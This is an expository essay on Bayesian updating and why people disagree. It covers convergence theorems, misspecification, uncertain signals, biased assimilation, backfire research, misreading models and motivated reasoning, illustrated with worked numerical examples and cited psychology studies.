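Reaching even odds takes less than five months with one observation a day, but longer than a human lifetime with one a year. Another 31 observations would then raise the probability to 95%. If the likelihood ratio were 2 instead of 1.1, reaching even odds would take only 20 observations. Someone who gives each observation 0.3 of its proper weight, as people roughly did in the chip experiments, would need 484 at the original ratio of 1.1.

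These figures hold only if every observation points the same way, which is rare with weak evidence. Suppose the probability of a wet summer is 55% under the hypothesis and 50% under its rival. A wet summer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a dry one has a ratio of 0.9. If the hypothesis is true, 45 summers in 100 will be dry, and they cancel about nine-tenths of the progress made by the wet ones. A sceptic who starts at a million to one against the hypothesis now needs about 2,760 summers on average to reach even odds. Someone still unconvinced after seventy summers has therefore made no mistake with the evidence, though the starting odds may still need justifying.

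Extreme priors slow down merging in the same way. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins, drawing the bias of each from the prior of the person who expects few heads. dₙ was below 0.30 for only 14% of the coins after 500 tosses, and for 68% after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that land heads fewer than 4 times in 1,000, which the other person had thought almost impossible. The theorem holds for these coins too, but it doesn't specify how many tosses merging takes.

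### Rivals that predict the same data

More data cannot help us choose between two hypotheses that give every possible observation the same probability. Belot's example is a coin that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter, and that has a two-to-one bias towards either heads or tails. A record of the tosses will reveal the direction of the bias. But for a nickel and a dime with the same bias, the likelihood ratio is 1 on every toss. If Ruth thinks a nickel is five times as probable as a dime, whichever way the coin is biased, she will still think so after a million tosses.

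Statisticians call this nonidentifiability. Huttegger points out in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that Bayesians do not expect to reach the truth in such cases. Their posteriors converge, but the limit may be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The tosses can still change a person's belief about the coin's denomination if the person connects the denomination with something the tosses reveal. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think the coin is equally likely to be a nickel or a dime. Ruth believes that 80% of nickels lean towards heads and 80% of dimes towards tails, and Omar believes the reverse. After a few hundred tosses, both know that the coin leans towards heads. Ruth now assigns a probability of 0.8 to the coin being a nickel, and Omar assigns 0.2.

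They agreed about the denomination at the start, saw the same tosses, applied Bayes' rule correctly and moved in opposite directions, so polarization does not prove that anybody reasoned badly. Their disagreement is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem because the theorem is about predictions of the data, and they make identical predictions about every future toss. People often argue about an unobserved fact that they are trying to infer from the data.

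### When the truth is not on the list

Edwards's participants knew that the bag was either 70% red or 30% red. Suppose the experimenter had lied and used a bag that was 60% red. A hundred chips would then contain about 60 red and 40 blue, a surplus of 20 red, and the odds in favour of the 70% bag would be (7/3)^20, or about 23 million to one. The participant would become practically certain, wrongly, that the bag was 70% red, and drawing more chips would increase that certainty.

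This is misspecification, and in simple cases like this one, belief settles on whichever listed hypothesis is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the truth predicts the data better than the hypothesis does. If the true share of red chips is q and a hypothesis puts it at p, the divergence is

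q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When q is 0.6, this comes to 0.02 for the 70% bag and 0.19 for the 30% bag, so long-run data favor the 70% bag. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) note in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describing Berk's work, that belief may also never settle. This happens if the bag is exactly half red, because the two listed bags are then equally far from the truth and chance alone decides which is ahead. After 100 chips, there is a 37% probability that the odds favour one bag or the other by more than 4,700 to one. If the draws continue, the favourite will keep changing forever, yet the participant will be very confident at most moments.

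If 600 of 1,000 chips are red, anyone not working from the list could see that the 70% bag is a terrible explanation, since it would produce so few red chips less than once in a billion tries. Bayes' rule still favors the 70% bag, because it only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, and the 30% bag does even worse. To find a better explanation, the participant has to doubt the list and think of another bag, which the rule doesn't cover.

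### Signals of uncertain meaning

In all of these examples, the learner knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues asked what happens when she is unsure of those probabilities too. In one of their examples, inspectors visit a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they will suspect their instruments or the local geology rather than conclude that every building hides a nuclear facility.

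Call the state of the world A if there is a programme and B if there is not. If Ruth knew that residue turns up at 70% of sites in state A and 30% in state B, the inspections would be the same as drawing chips from a bag, and she would learn the truth. Suppose instead that she has only a rough idea of these shares. Let f_A(p) be the density of her belief that a share p of sites will show residue if there is a programme, meaning how much probability she places around that value, and let f_B(p) be the same for no programme. If r of the first n sites show residue, the probability of those findings in state A is

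∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) f_A(p) dp

and in state B it is the same expression with f_B. As n grows, the term p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) turns into a narrow spike at the observed share, ρ = r/n. The density matters only where the spike is, so the integral becomes the size of the spike times f_A(ρ). The spike is the same in both states and cancels when Ruth compares them, which leaves

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

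With the bags of chips, every draw multiplied the odds again, so they grew without limit. Here an endless series of inspections amounts to one piece of evidence, the share ρ, with one likelihood ratio. As long as both densities are above zero at ρ, that ratio is finite and Ruth never becomes certain. If Omar has a different prior, his final belief will match hers only by coincidence.

The lasting disagreement can be large even when both people are almost sure what the signals mean. Suppose Ruth starts with a probability of 1/3 for a programme and Omar with 2/3. Ruth is 99% confident that the share of sites with residue will be within a point of 70% if there is a programme and within a point of 30% if there is not. Omar is equally confident, but his figures are 75% and 25%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that residue is uninformative, so that every share is equally likely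 whether or not there is a programme.

Ruth's density for state A is then about 49.5 (0.01 + 0.99/0.02) between 69% and 71%, and 0.01 everywhere else. If the share turns out to be 70%, her likelihood ratio is 49.5/0.01, or nearly 5,000, and she becomes almost certain of a programme. Omar expected either 75% or 25%, so for him 70% has a density of 0.01 in both states and his likelihood ratio is 1. He concludes that the findings are worthless and stays at 2/3.

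| Long-run share of sites with residue | Ruth's final probability of a programme | Omar's final probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/3 | almost 1 | about 2/3 |
| 70% | almost 1 | 2/3 | about 1/3 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 2/3 | about 2/3 |
| 25% | 1/3 | almost 0 | about 1/3 |

Whatever the inspectors find, the probabilities Ruth and Omar give to the bomb end up at least about a third apart. Before the inspections begin, each is 99% sure of learning the truth and 99% sure that the other won't. They come to agree about how often future inspections will find residue, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires, but still disagree about the bomb.

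Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some example of this kind exists however small the doubt is. The 1% could be one in a billion, and the expected shares could be 70% and 70.1%. They also show that when the doubt is tiny, the two people's beliefs stay close for a long time before diverging. A few dozen inspections are too few to distinguish 70% from 75%, so at that stage both people read the findings the same way.

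Omar's reaction is odd, though. He expected residue at 75% of sites and treats 70% as meaningless, when most people would treat it as slightly weaker evidence than they had expected. The result also depends on how quickly the probability a person gives to a surprise falls as the surprise gets larger. Under some smoothness conditions, if it falls as fast as the tails of a bell curve, a little uncertainty about the signals causes only a little lasting disagreement, but if it falls slowly, the same uncertainty can cause a lot. In public disputes, people are often very unsure what a piece of evidence indicates, or whether the source reporting it is honest, and then lasting disagreement doesn't require a case as contrived as Omar's.

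Ruth and Omar keep track of everything they know, but the economists Isaac Loh and Gregory Phelan, in *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (2019), studied people who hold a separate probability for each of several questions and forget how the answers are connected. Seeing more shared information can make these people disagree more strongly.

For example, a company's sales have fallen, and an audit establishes that either the product or the advertising is to blame, but not both. Before the audit, a manager gave the product a 60% chance of being at fault and the advertising 50%. The probability that only the product was at fault was therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability that only the advertising was at fault was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The manager now blames the product with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and the advertising with probability 0.4.

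A second audit that repeats the finding should change nothing. But suppose the manager remembers only the two numbers and treats them as independent. The same calculation now compares 0.6 × 0.6 with 0.4 × 0.4, and the probability that the product is to blame rises to 0.69. Three more identical audits raise it to 0.84, 0.96 and then above 0.99. A colleague who began with a 40% probability that the product was to blame moves just as far in the other direction. After five identical reports, a difference of 20 points has become almost total disagreement, and each thinks the reports support their view.

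### Whether the theorems make Bayesians overconfident

Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians because they imply that a Bayesian must be certain of converging to the truth, even on questions where, he argues, failure is typical.

Suppose a learner sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the string is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits forever. No finite stretch can settle this, because any stretch could be the start of a longer repeating block, and any repetition could break down later. Belot calls a prior open-minded on the question if, whatever the learner has seen so far, some further digits would bring her probability for "periodic" to at least a half and others would bring it below a half.

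An opponent who knows her prior can fool such a learner forever by showing her digits that alternately push her probability above and below a half. Belot turns this into a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like. The player who wants her to keep changing her mind can succeed whatever the other does. In topology, the mathematics of closeness and limits, this means that the strings that defeat her form a "large" set and the strings on which she succeeds form a "small" one. Yet by Doob's theorem she must give the large set a probability of zero.

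He gives the example of a weather forecaster in a place where it snows on exactly those days when she has put the chance of snow below 50%. Her forecasts are on the wrong side of 50% every day. If she is a Bayesian, she began by giving zero probability to any sequence of days that would make her forecasts match the weather this badly.

Belot grants that every open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on most strings in this sense. He complains that Bayesians, unlike other people, cannot adopt a method while admitting that it might fail.

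Huttegger replied in 2015 that topological size and probability often conflict, and that nothing obliges a person to think a set of strings likely because it is topologically large. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski and colleagues argue that Belot's topological standard defeats itself, because it demands extreme opinions about how often each outcome will occur in the long run. In Belot's own game, for example, a player can add enough 0s to bring the share of 1s close to zero, then enough 1s to bring it close to 100%, and repeat this forever. A person who expected whatever is topologically typical would have to expect every coin to behave like that. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty instead by whether new facts can change rival scientific opinions in a way that resolves the disputes between them.

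Huttegger also observes that nobody ever sees an infinite string. Any string on which the learner fails matches, for its first million digits or any other finite number, a string on which she succeeds. He proposes a mathematical framework that ignores differences no finite set of observations could detect, and in that framework the failures disappear. Seven years later, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he criticizes this approach for explaining the worry away and offers an alternative that leaves room for modesty.

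The newer approach treats the sequence of tosses as infinitely long but gives it a last toss. Ruth's probability that the last toss of a fair coin will land heads stays at 1/2 through every toss she could live to see, and she knows this in advance. But she can reasonably expect a finite number of tosses to bring her close to the coin's long-run frequency of heads. So a Bayesian can be modest about some questions and confident about others, and Doob's theorem remains true.

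Adam Elga, a philosopher, blamed an assumption called countable additivity. It requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this assumption, and Doob's theorem can fail without it. Elga described a learner whose probabilities violate it and who is certain that her beliefs on a particular question will not converge to the truth. Gong and colleagues doubt that this counts as modesty. They show that some priors that are modest in this sense, including a class that Nielsen and Stewart proposed, make the learner completely certain on some question whatever she sees, with a real chance that she is certain of a falsehood. She then acts exactly like someone who never had any doubts.

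Huttegger and Cisewski and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about topology. But their replies don't resolve the cases of the snow forecaster and the man who is certain that a fair coin lands heads one time in three. A person's confidence that evidence will correct her comes from the same prior that may be mistaken, so it gives others little reason to think it will.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

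The theorems assume that people use the data they are given. The economists Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel tested this in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), using a problem much like Eddy's mammogram question. A project has a 15% chance of being a success, and a test of the project is correct 80% of the time. If the test is positive, how likely is the project to be a success?

The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. People who ignore the low starting chance answer 80%. Participants faced the problem for 200 rounds and learned after each one whether the project had succeeded.

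In 200 rounds, a participant can expect about 58 positive tests, and about 24 of those projects will succeed. If the success rate after a positive test were 80%, about 46 would succeed. The likelihood ratio in favour of 41% over 80% is about a billion to one, so a participant who kept count and gave the correct figure even a tiny prior probability would have ended up near it.

Many participants nevertheless kept giving answers that were far too high. In another version, Esponda and colleagues did not tell participants the 15% or the 80%, leaving them only the feedback to go on. By the end, these participants were closer to the correct answer than those who had known both numbers from the start. The researchers argue that people who could work out an answer at the beginning trusted it, and so paid less attention to the feedback.

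## How a strong belief changes the reading of new evidence

Most evidence is less clear than the feedback in Esponda and colleagues' experiment, where each project plainly succeeded or failed. The participants paid too little attention to that feedback, but they could hardly misread it. When people have to decide what a vague exam answer or a disputed study shows, they rely partly on what they already believe.

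### Counting a belief twice

Bayes' rule uses the prior only once. A woman who thinks a claim is very improbable can hear a good report in its favor, raise her estimate of its probability by the right amount, and still not believe it.

A strong belief can mislead a person when it also affects what she takes the evidence to be. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, give the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. Suppose she thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the pupil has mastered the material, and the unclear answer is equally probable whether or not he has. She may reasonably guess that he meant the right thing and mark it as correct. Her mistake is to then treat the mark as new evidence about the pupil. If correct answers are twice as probable from pupils who have mastered the material, marking five unclear answers this way raises her odds from 3 to 1 to 96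 to 1, when they should not have changed. A colleague who started at 3 to 1 against the pupil could mark the same answers wrong and end up just as sure of the opposite.

Rabin and Schrag also retell a story from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked why he was so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience." Popper replied that, with this case, Adler's experience was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold.

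### The death penalty study

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same mixed evidence to people with opposite beliefs. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views. Half supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side had the better study on average.

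Students first saw a card with only the result, then read about the method, along with criticisms and replies. They rated the studies and the changes in their own views on scales from −8 to +8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
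| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 |

The first two rows show biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes. This isn't always a mistake, since someone with good reasons to think that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to doubt a study that finds otherwise. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, but thought it was a mistake to then use those judgments as further support for the belief. The last two rows seem to show people making that mistake. Both groups reported moving toward each result after seeing only the result cards. But after reading the details, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had left them slightly more in favor of the death penalty.

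Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker. Extra scrutiny of a surprising claim can be sensible. But people who check only the arguments they disagree with will miss the flaws in those they agree with, even if every flaw they find is real.

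### What happened when researchers measured attitudes directly

The students in the 1979 study reported how much their own views had changed, and such reports can be wrong. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarization in the changes people reported. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent.

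Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also objected that the original study had no comparison group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so the study couldn't show what effect the evidence had. They repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and found the same pattern of ratings, and participants reported even larger changes in their attitudes. In an appendix to the version published in 2020, they added that no replication that measured people's attitudes before and after they read the evidence had found polarization.

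Other participants in the same experiment read two studies that agreed, or studies with inconclusive results. The paper's *Errata* give the total as 686. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two studies finding deterrence ended up about one point higher than those who read two finding the opposite. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents. Attitudes to the penalty itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

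Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Many were small, and only 11 were statistically significant. The averages could also hide a few people who moved the other way. Still, people can call a study poor and learn something from it, and these results make it hard to treat the 1979 study as evidence that people usually move away from facts they dislike.

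A 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross provides better evidence of polarization, because the researchers randomly assigned which belief each participant was led to form. Seventy undergraduates learned about a nine-year-old girl and watched her in a playground, in either a rich or a poor neighborhood. Some then estimated her reading level, putting it at grade 4.29 if they had seen the rich neighborhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. The rest also watched the same video of her answering some questions well and others badly before giving their estimates, which were 4.67 and 3.71. Seeing the same evidence had more than doubled the gap. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than twenty people. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, also note that the ratings diverged on only four of eight measures.

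### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

It is usually hard to say how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief, but when the evidence turns out to be fictitious, the belief should go back to what it was before.

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false scores. According to *Belief Perseverance*, an online summary, the scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the scores in advance and at random. Participants understood this, but those with high scores still rated their own ability higher than those with low scores did. Observers who had watched both the task and the explanation also continued to rate the high scorers as more able. When the researchers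 also described how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, participants generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same thing with a belief about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter took risks, and the other half read that he was cautious. Students wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Most of them then learned that the cases were invented and that other students had read the opposite ones.

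All the students later predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. Among students who still believed the case studies, the predictions of those whose cases favored risk-taking and those whose cases favored caution differed by 53 percentage points. Among students who knew the cases were false, the difference was 37 points, so about 70% of the effect survived. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of this to the explanations students had come up with. A student who has worked out why a daring firefighter would save more people still has that reason after learning that the cases were false. That reason has some value, but the other half of the students found equally good reasons for the opposite conclusion, and neither half had looked for reasons on both sides.

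The students may also have had some doubts about an experimenter who had just admitted lying to them. That would explain part of the gap, though they all said afterwards that they understood the correction.

### The record on backfire

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it contradicted. In their experiment, which *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes, participants read a mock news article quoting President Bush in a way that implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added the official finding that Iraq had none. Conservatives who read this correction agreed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not see it.

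This movement of a belief away from the message received is called backfire, and it soon became a common explanation of stubborn political beliefs. But *Processing political misinformation* points out that Nyhan and Reifler collected those data in 2005, and when they tried again in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives too. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues and found backfire in one. A different result has held up somewhat better. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people already wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and they found the same effect a year later.

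Some apparent backfire is noise. If people's answers to a question vary from week to week for no reason, some people will seem to believe a myth more after a correction. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that the items that seemed to backfire were mostly those that measured belief unreliably.

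Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, writes that other researchers and the media exaggerated how general his early backfire finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a recent review, also calls backfire uncommon. But it describes a remaining risk that people may store a claim such as "the vaccine is dangerous" with a mental note that it is false, and later forget the note.

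Researchers disagree about how much corrections help. A meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 245 results on scientific misinformation and put the average effect of debunking at 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In their *Reply* (2026), Chan and Albarracín defended combining studies of how well corrections work with studies of how much misinformation persists, partly on the grounds that most experiments had examined only one or the other.

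When corrections do help, the effect may not last. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the change disappeared within two weeks unless people received reminders. A false belief can therefore last for years even if every correction works at first.

### A model of misreading

Rabin and Schrag modeled a person who sometimes misreads evidence against her current view. She has to decide which of two hypotheses is true, and she receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. She correctly reads signals that agree with her view, but she misreads a contrary signal as support with probability q. She doesn't know that she does this, and she applies Bayes' rule to what she thinks she saw.

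Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time, that she misreads 40% of contrary ones, and that she currently favors the false hypothesis. Three signals in ten really do support her. Of the other seven, she misreads 40%, so the share that seems to support her is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

After 100 signals, about 70 have contradicted her belief, but she has counted 58 as supporting it and 42 as contradicting it. That surplus of 16 multiplies the odds she gives her belief by (7/3)^16, or about 770,000.

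In general, she perceives support in a share (1 − θ) + θq of cases. She grows surer of the falsehood, on average, if this is more than a half:

(1 − θ) + θq > 1/2, which gives q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

The threshold is about 9% for signals that are right 55% of the time, 29% for those right 70% of the time, and 44% for those right 90% of the time. When evidence is weak, even a slight bias can therefore leave her permanently wrong. If her bias is below the threshold, she will abandon a false view every time she adopts it and eventually settle on the truth.

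Above the threshold, she may still be lucky and favor the truth early. The slot machine calculation gives the odds. On the false side, her chance of ever slipping back by one signal is 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. On the true side, where 82% of signals seem to support her, it is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. If W is the probability that she starts undecided and ends certain of the falsehood, then

W = 0.3 × (0.28 + 0.72W) + 0.7 × 0.22W

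and W is about 13%. If she starts out 84% sure of the falsehood, which is two signals' worth, the figure rises to 54%.

Misreading contrary evidence does more harm than overlooking it. In Rabin and Schrag's model, someone who overlooks contrary signals must miss more than 57% of them to become more confident in a false belief, exactly twice the share they would have to misread. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. More than half of those who started with a slight blur identified the pictures, but fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur did, although everyone saw the same final image. Rabin and Schrag note that the severe-blur group may have stopped taking in new information, which would be overlooking evidence rather than misreading it.

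The model also predicts who will be overconfident. Suppose the woman perceives three signals for a hypothesis and then two against it. She counts one more signal for it than against it, so she gives it a probability of 70%. But she may have misread the second and third signals, while the two contrary ones must be real. An observer who knew about her bias would put the probability at 46%. If she had perceived the two contrary signals first, the observer would put the probability at 79%, because she reached her new view despite a bias against it. People who have recently changed their minds should therefore tend to be less confident than their evidence warrants.

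Rabin and Schrag simply assume that people misread contrary evidence. Fryer and colleagues offer a reason, which is that people remember their interpretation of an ambiguous event and forget that it was ambiguous. Suppose the evidence arrives in this order, where "ab" could mean either:

a, b, ab, ab, a, ab, b, b

Leaving out the three ambiguous signals, there are three for B and two for A. Someone who leans slightly towards A reads each ambiguous signal as one for A, and remembers five for A and three for B. Someone who leans towards B remembers six for B and two for A. Given enough ambiguous signals, these two people can become certain of opposite things.

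In an online experiment, Fryer and colleagues had over 600 people read summaries of real research on the death penalty and climate change. Participants' prior beliefs affected how they interpreted the summaries, but the correlation was only about 0.1. More than half of participants moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics, but three-quarters would do so by chance if movements in either direction were equally likely. The overall spread of beliefs grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

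### Trapped priors

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander has proposed that some beliefs become "trapped priors," which no amount of ordinary evidence can correct. His main example is a man with a phobia of dogs who spends a day in a room with a calm Rottweiler and comes out more afraid. Alexander explains that perception combines raw experience with expectation, as when people given white wine dyed red say it tastes like red wine. The man expects terror so strongly that he perceives the calm dog as terrifying, which confirms his expectation. Alexander thinks strong emotion makes this worse by reducing the attention people give to raw experience, but that it could happen without any emotion. He suggests that political zealots are trapped in the same way.

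Some simple arithmetic shows that this explanation is incomplete. Measure danger from 0 to 10, and suppose that perception is a weighted average:

perceived danger = w × expected danger + (1 − w) × actual danger

If the man then moves his expectation a fraction k of the way towards what he perceived, he has moved it k(1 − w) of the way towards the actual danger. Suppose he expects a danger of 10, the dog's actual danger is 0, the weight on expectation (w) is 90%, and k is 10%. He perceives a danger of 9 and lowers his expectation to 9.9. He must meet 69 calm dogs to halve his fear, while someone who perceived them accurately would need to meet 7. His recovery is slow, but each calm dog reduces his fear. Several readers objected when the essay appeared that an experience blended with a fearful expectation should still be a little less frightening than the expectation.

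A man who fears dogs can stay too afraid, however many dogs he meets, if he gives his expectation more weight as he becomes more confident. Suppose he starts out as unsure of his expectation as of what a single dog shows him. Correct updating would move him half of the remaining way to the truth after the first dog, a third after the second and a quarter after the third. If he instead blends each experience with his expectation, gives the experience only those weights, and then updates on the blend, the fractions become a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth, which shrink so quickly that he never gets more than half of the way. If his initial fear has the weight of nine dogs, he never loses more than a tenth of it. Fryer and colleagues prove a result of this kind, in which beliefs always settle, but on a value biased towards the prior and the early signals.

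Evidence that a dog is harmless can make a man more afraid of dogs only if something reverses the direction of that evidence. One reader suggested that people store a label, such as "dangerous", and discard the probability. A man who thinks there is a 95% chance that a dog is dangerous runs away, and afterwards remembers one more dangerous dog. If he had labelled 99 of the last 100 dogs dangerous, the count is now 100 of 101, which is a slightly higher share. This is Rabin and Schrag's model in the case where people misread almost every signal that contradicts their belief.

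The fear can also count as a bad outcome in itself. The man had a dreadful day, and correctly learned that being near dogs is unpleasant for him. Another reader had seen this in a rescue dog that was afraid of people. Luring her towards strangers with treats made her worse, but she improved when strangers ignored her and she got treats for moving away. Both explanations fit the usual treatment for a phobia of dogs, which begins with pictures of them, because a person can judge a mild encounter "safe" and get through it without panicking.

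Other readers doubted that the prior was the problem. If a friend reports a polar bear in California, the listener may reasonably suspect a joke, so the report was weak evidence from the start. Or the listener may never consider that the bear is real, because "people make mistakes about bears" explains each report well enough. This would be a case of misspecification. Someone whose friends are all zealots also has reasons unrelated to perception for keeping a belief. Alexander admitted that he did not know why the brain would combine evidence the way his account requires, and he doubted that any prior could withstand overwhelming evidence. His political example, the 1979 death penalty study, relies on the self-reported changes that direct measurements have failed to confirm. His account is plausible for some phobias, but nobody has shown that it is a common reason for political disagreement.

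### Blaming the instrument

People can also read a result correctly and still protect their belief by blaming the result on something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and conditions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that a person can hold any statement true, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs.

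Good scientists also interpret new evidence in light of theories they already trust. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 with his general theory of relativity. Both of Le Verrier's guesses were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets.

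The psychologist Samuel Gershman has argued that protecting a central belief in this way can follow from Bayes' rule, because most of the blame should fall on whatever a person was less sure of. Suppose a man is 95% sure of a theory and 80% sure that his instrument works. A working instrument gives a contrary reading if and only if the theory is false, and a broken one does so half the time. A contrary reading therefore has a 10% chance of occurring if the theory is true and a 90% chance if it is false. After such a reading, his confidence in the theory falls from 95% to 68%, and in the instrument from 80% to 29%.

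A colleague who gave the theory only a 5% chance would see the same reading and trust the instrument more, at 88%. The two disagree about the quality of the evidence, much as the students did in 1979, but neither has made a mistake, and both have become less confident in the theory. The first man would be making a mistake if he dismissed the reading entirely and stayed at 95%, because the instrument is only probably at fault.

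The excuse becomes less plausible when independent checks agree. If a second instrument, equally reliable and unconnected with the first, gives the same contrary reading, his confidence in the theory drops to 19%, because the theory can now be true only if both instruments went wrong separately. But a single fault can explain any number of contrary results from the same source. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory would report against his theory whatever it found, and an 80% chance that its reports are accurate. The first contrary report lowers his confidence from 95% to 79%, and a thousand more from the same laboratory leave it there. Lowering it further would take evidence from a source that he doesn't suspect of the same fault.

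## Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, what a person wants affects what they conclude. They have a directional goal, meaning that they want to reach a particular conclusion, and they usually don't know that it is influencing them. The man who blamed his instrument for a contrary reading could have done so without wanting his theory to be true. A colleague who was just as confident in the theory but hoped it would fail should have divided the blame between the theory and the instrument in the same way.

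### Kunda's theory

Early social psychologists assumed that people tend to believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment offered as proof had another explanation. For example, a student who credits her good marks to talent and her bad ones to luck may be protecting her pride, or she may usually have done well, which makes bad luck a likely explanation for a bad mark.

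In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) proposed that wishes influence beliefs through ordinary thinking. People with an accuracy goal think harder and use the methods they consider best, while people with a directional goal, who want to reach a particular conclusion, use the memories and rules most likely to support it. Because people with a directional goal also want to be rational, they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have searched their memory only for support.

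Kunda's best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned which conclusion participants would want to reach. In one that she ran with William Klein, participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. All of them first saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him to be their partner rated him as better at history than did those who expected to play against him. Prior beliefs can't explain the difference, because participants had no reason to think a partner would know more history than an opponent.

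The experiment also showed the limit that Kunda proposed. Even the man's future opponents rated him above average, because they could not explain away a perfect score. But they could play it down. Compared with his future partners, they thought that the average student would do better on the questions and that luck mattered more.

In an earlier study, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men's consumption made no difference to their opinion of the article, and neither did women's when the article described the risk as minor. The study is weaker evidence because the women had chosen how much caffeine to consume, so those who consumed a lot may already have had different beliefs about it from those who consumed little. Kunda used the men to check for this,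 assuming they had heard the same things about caffeine as the women.

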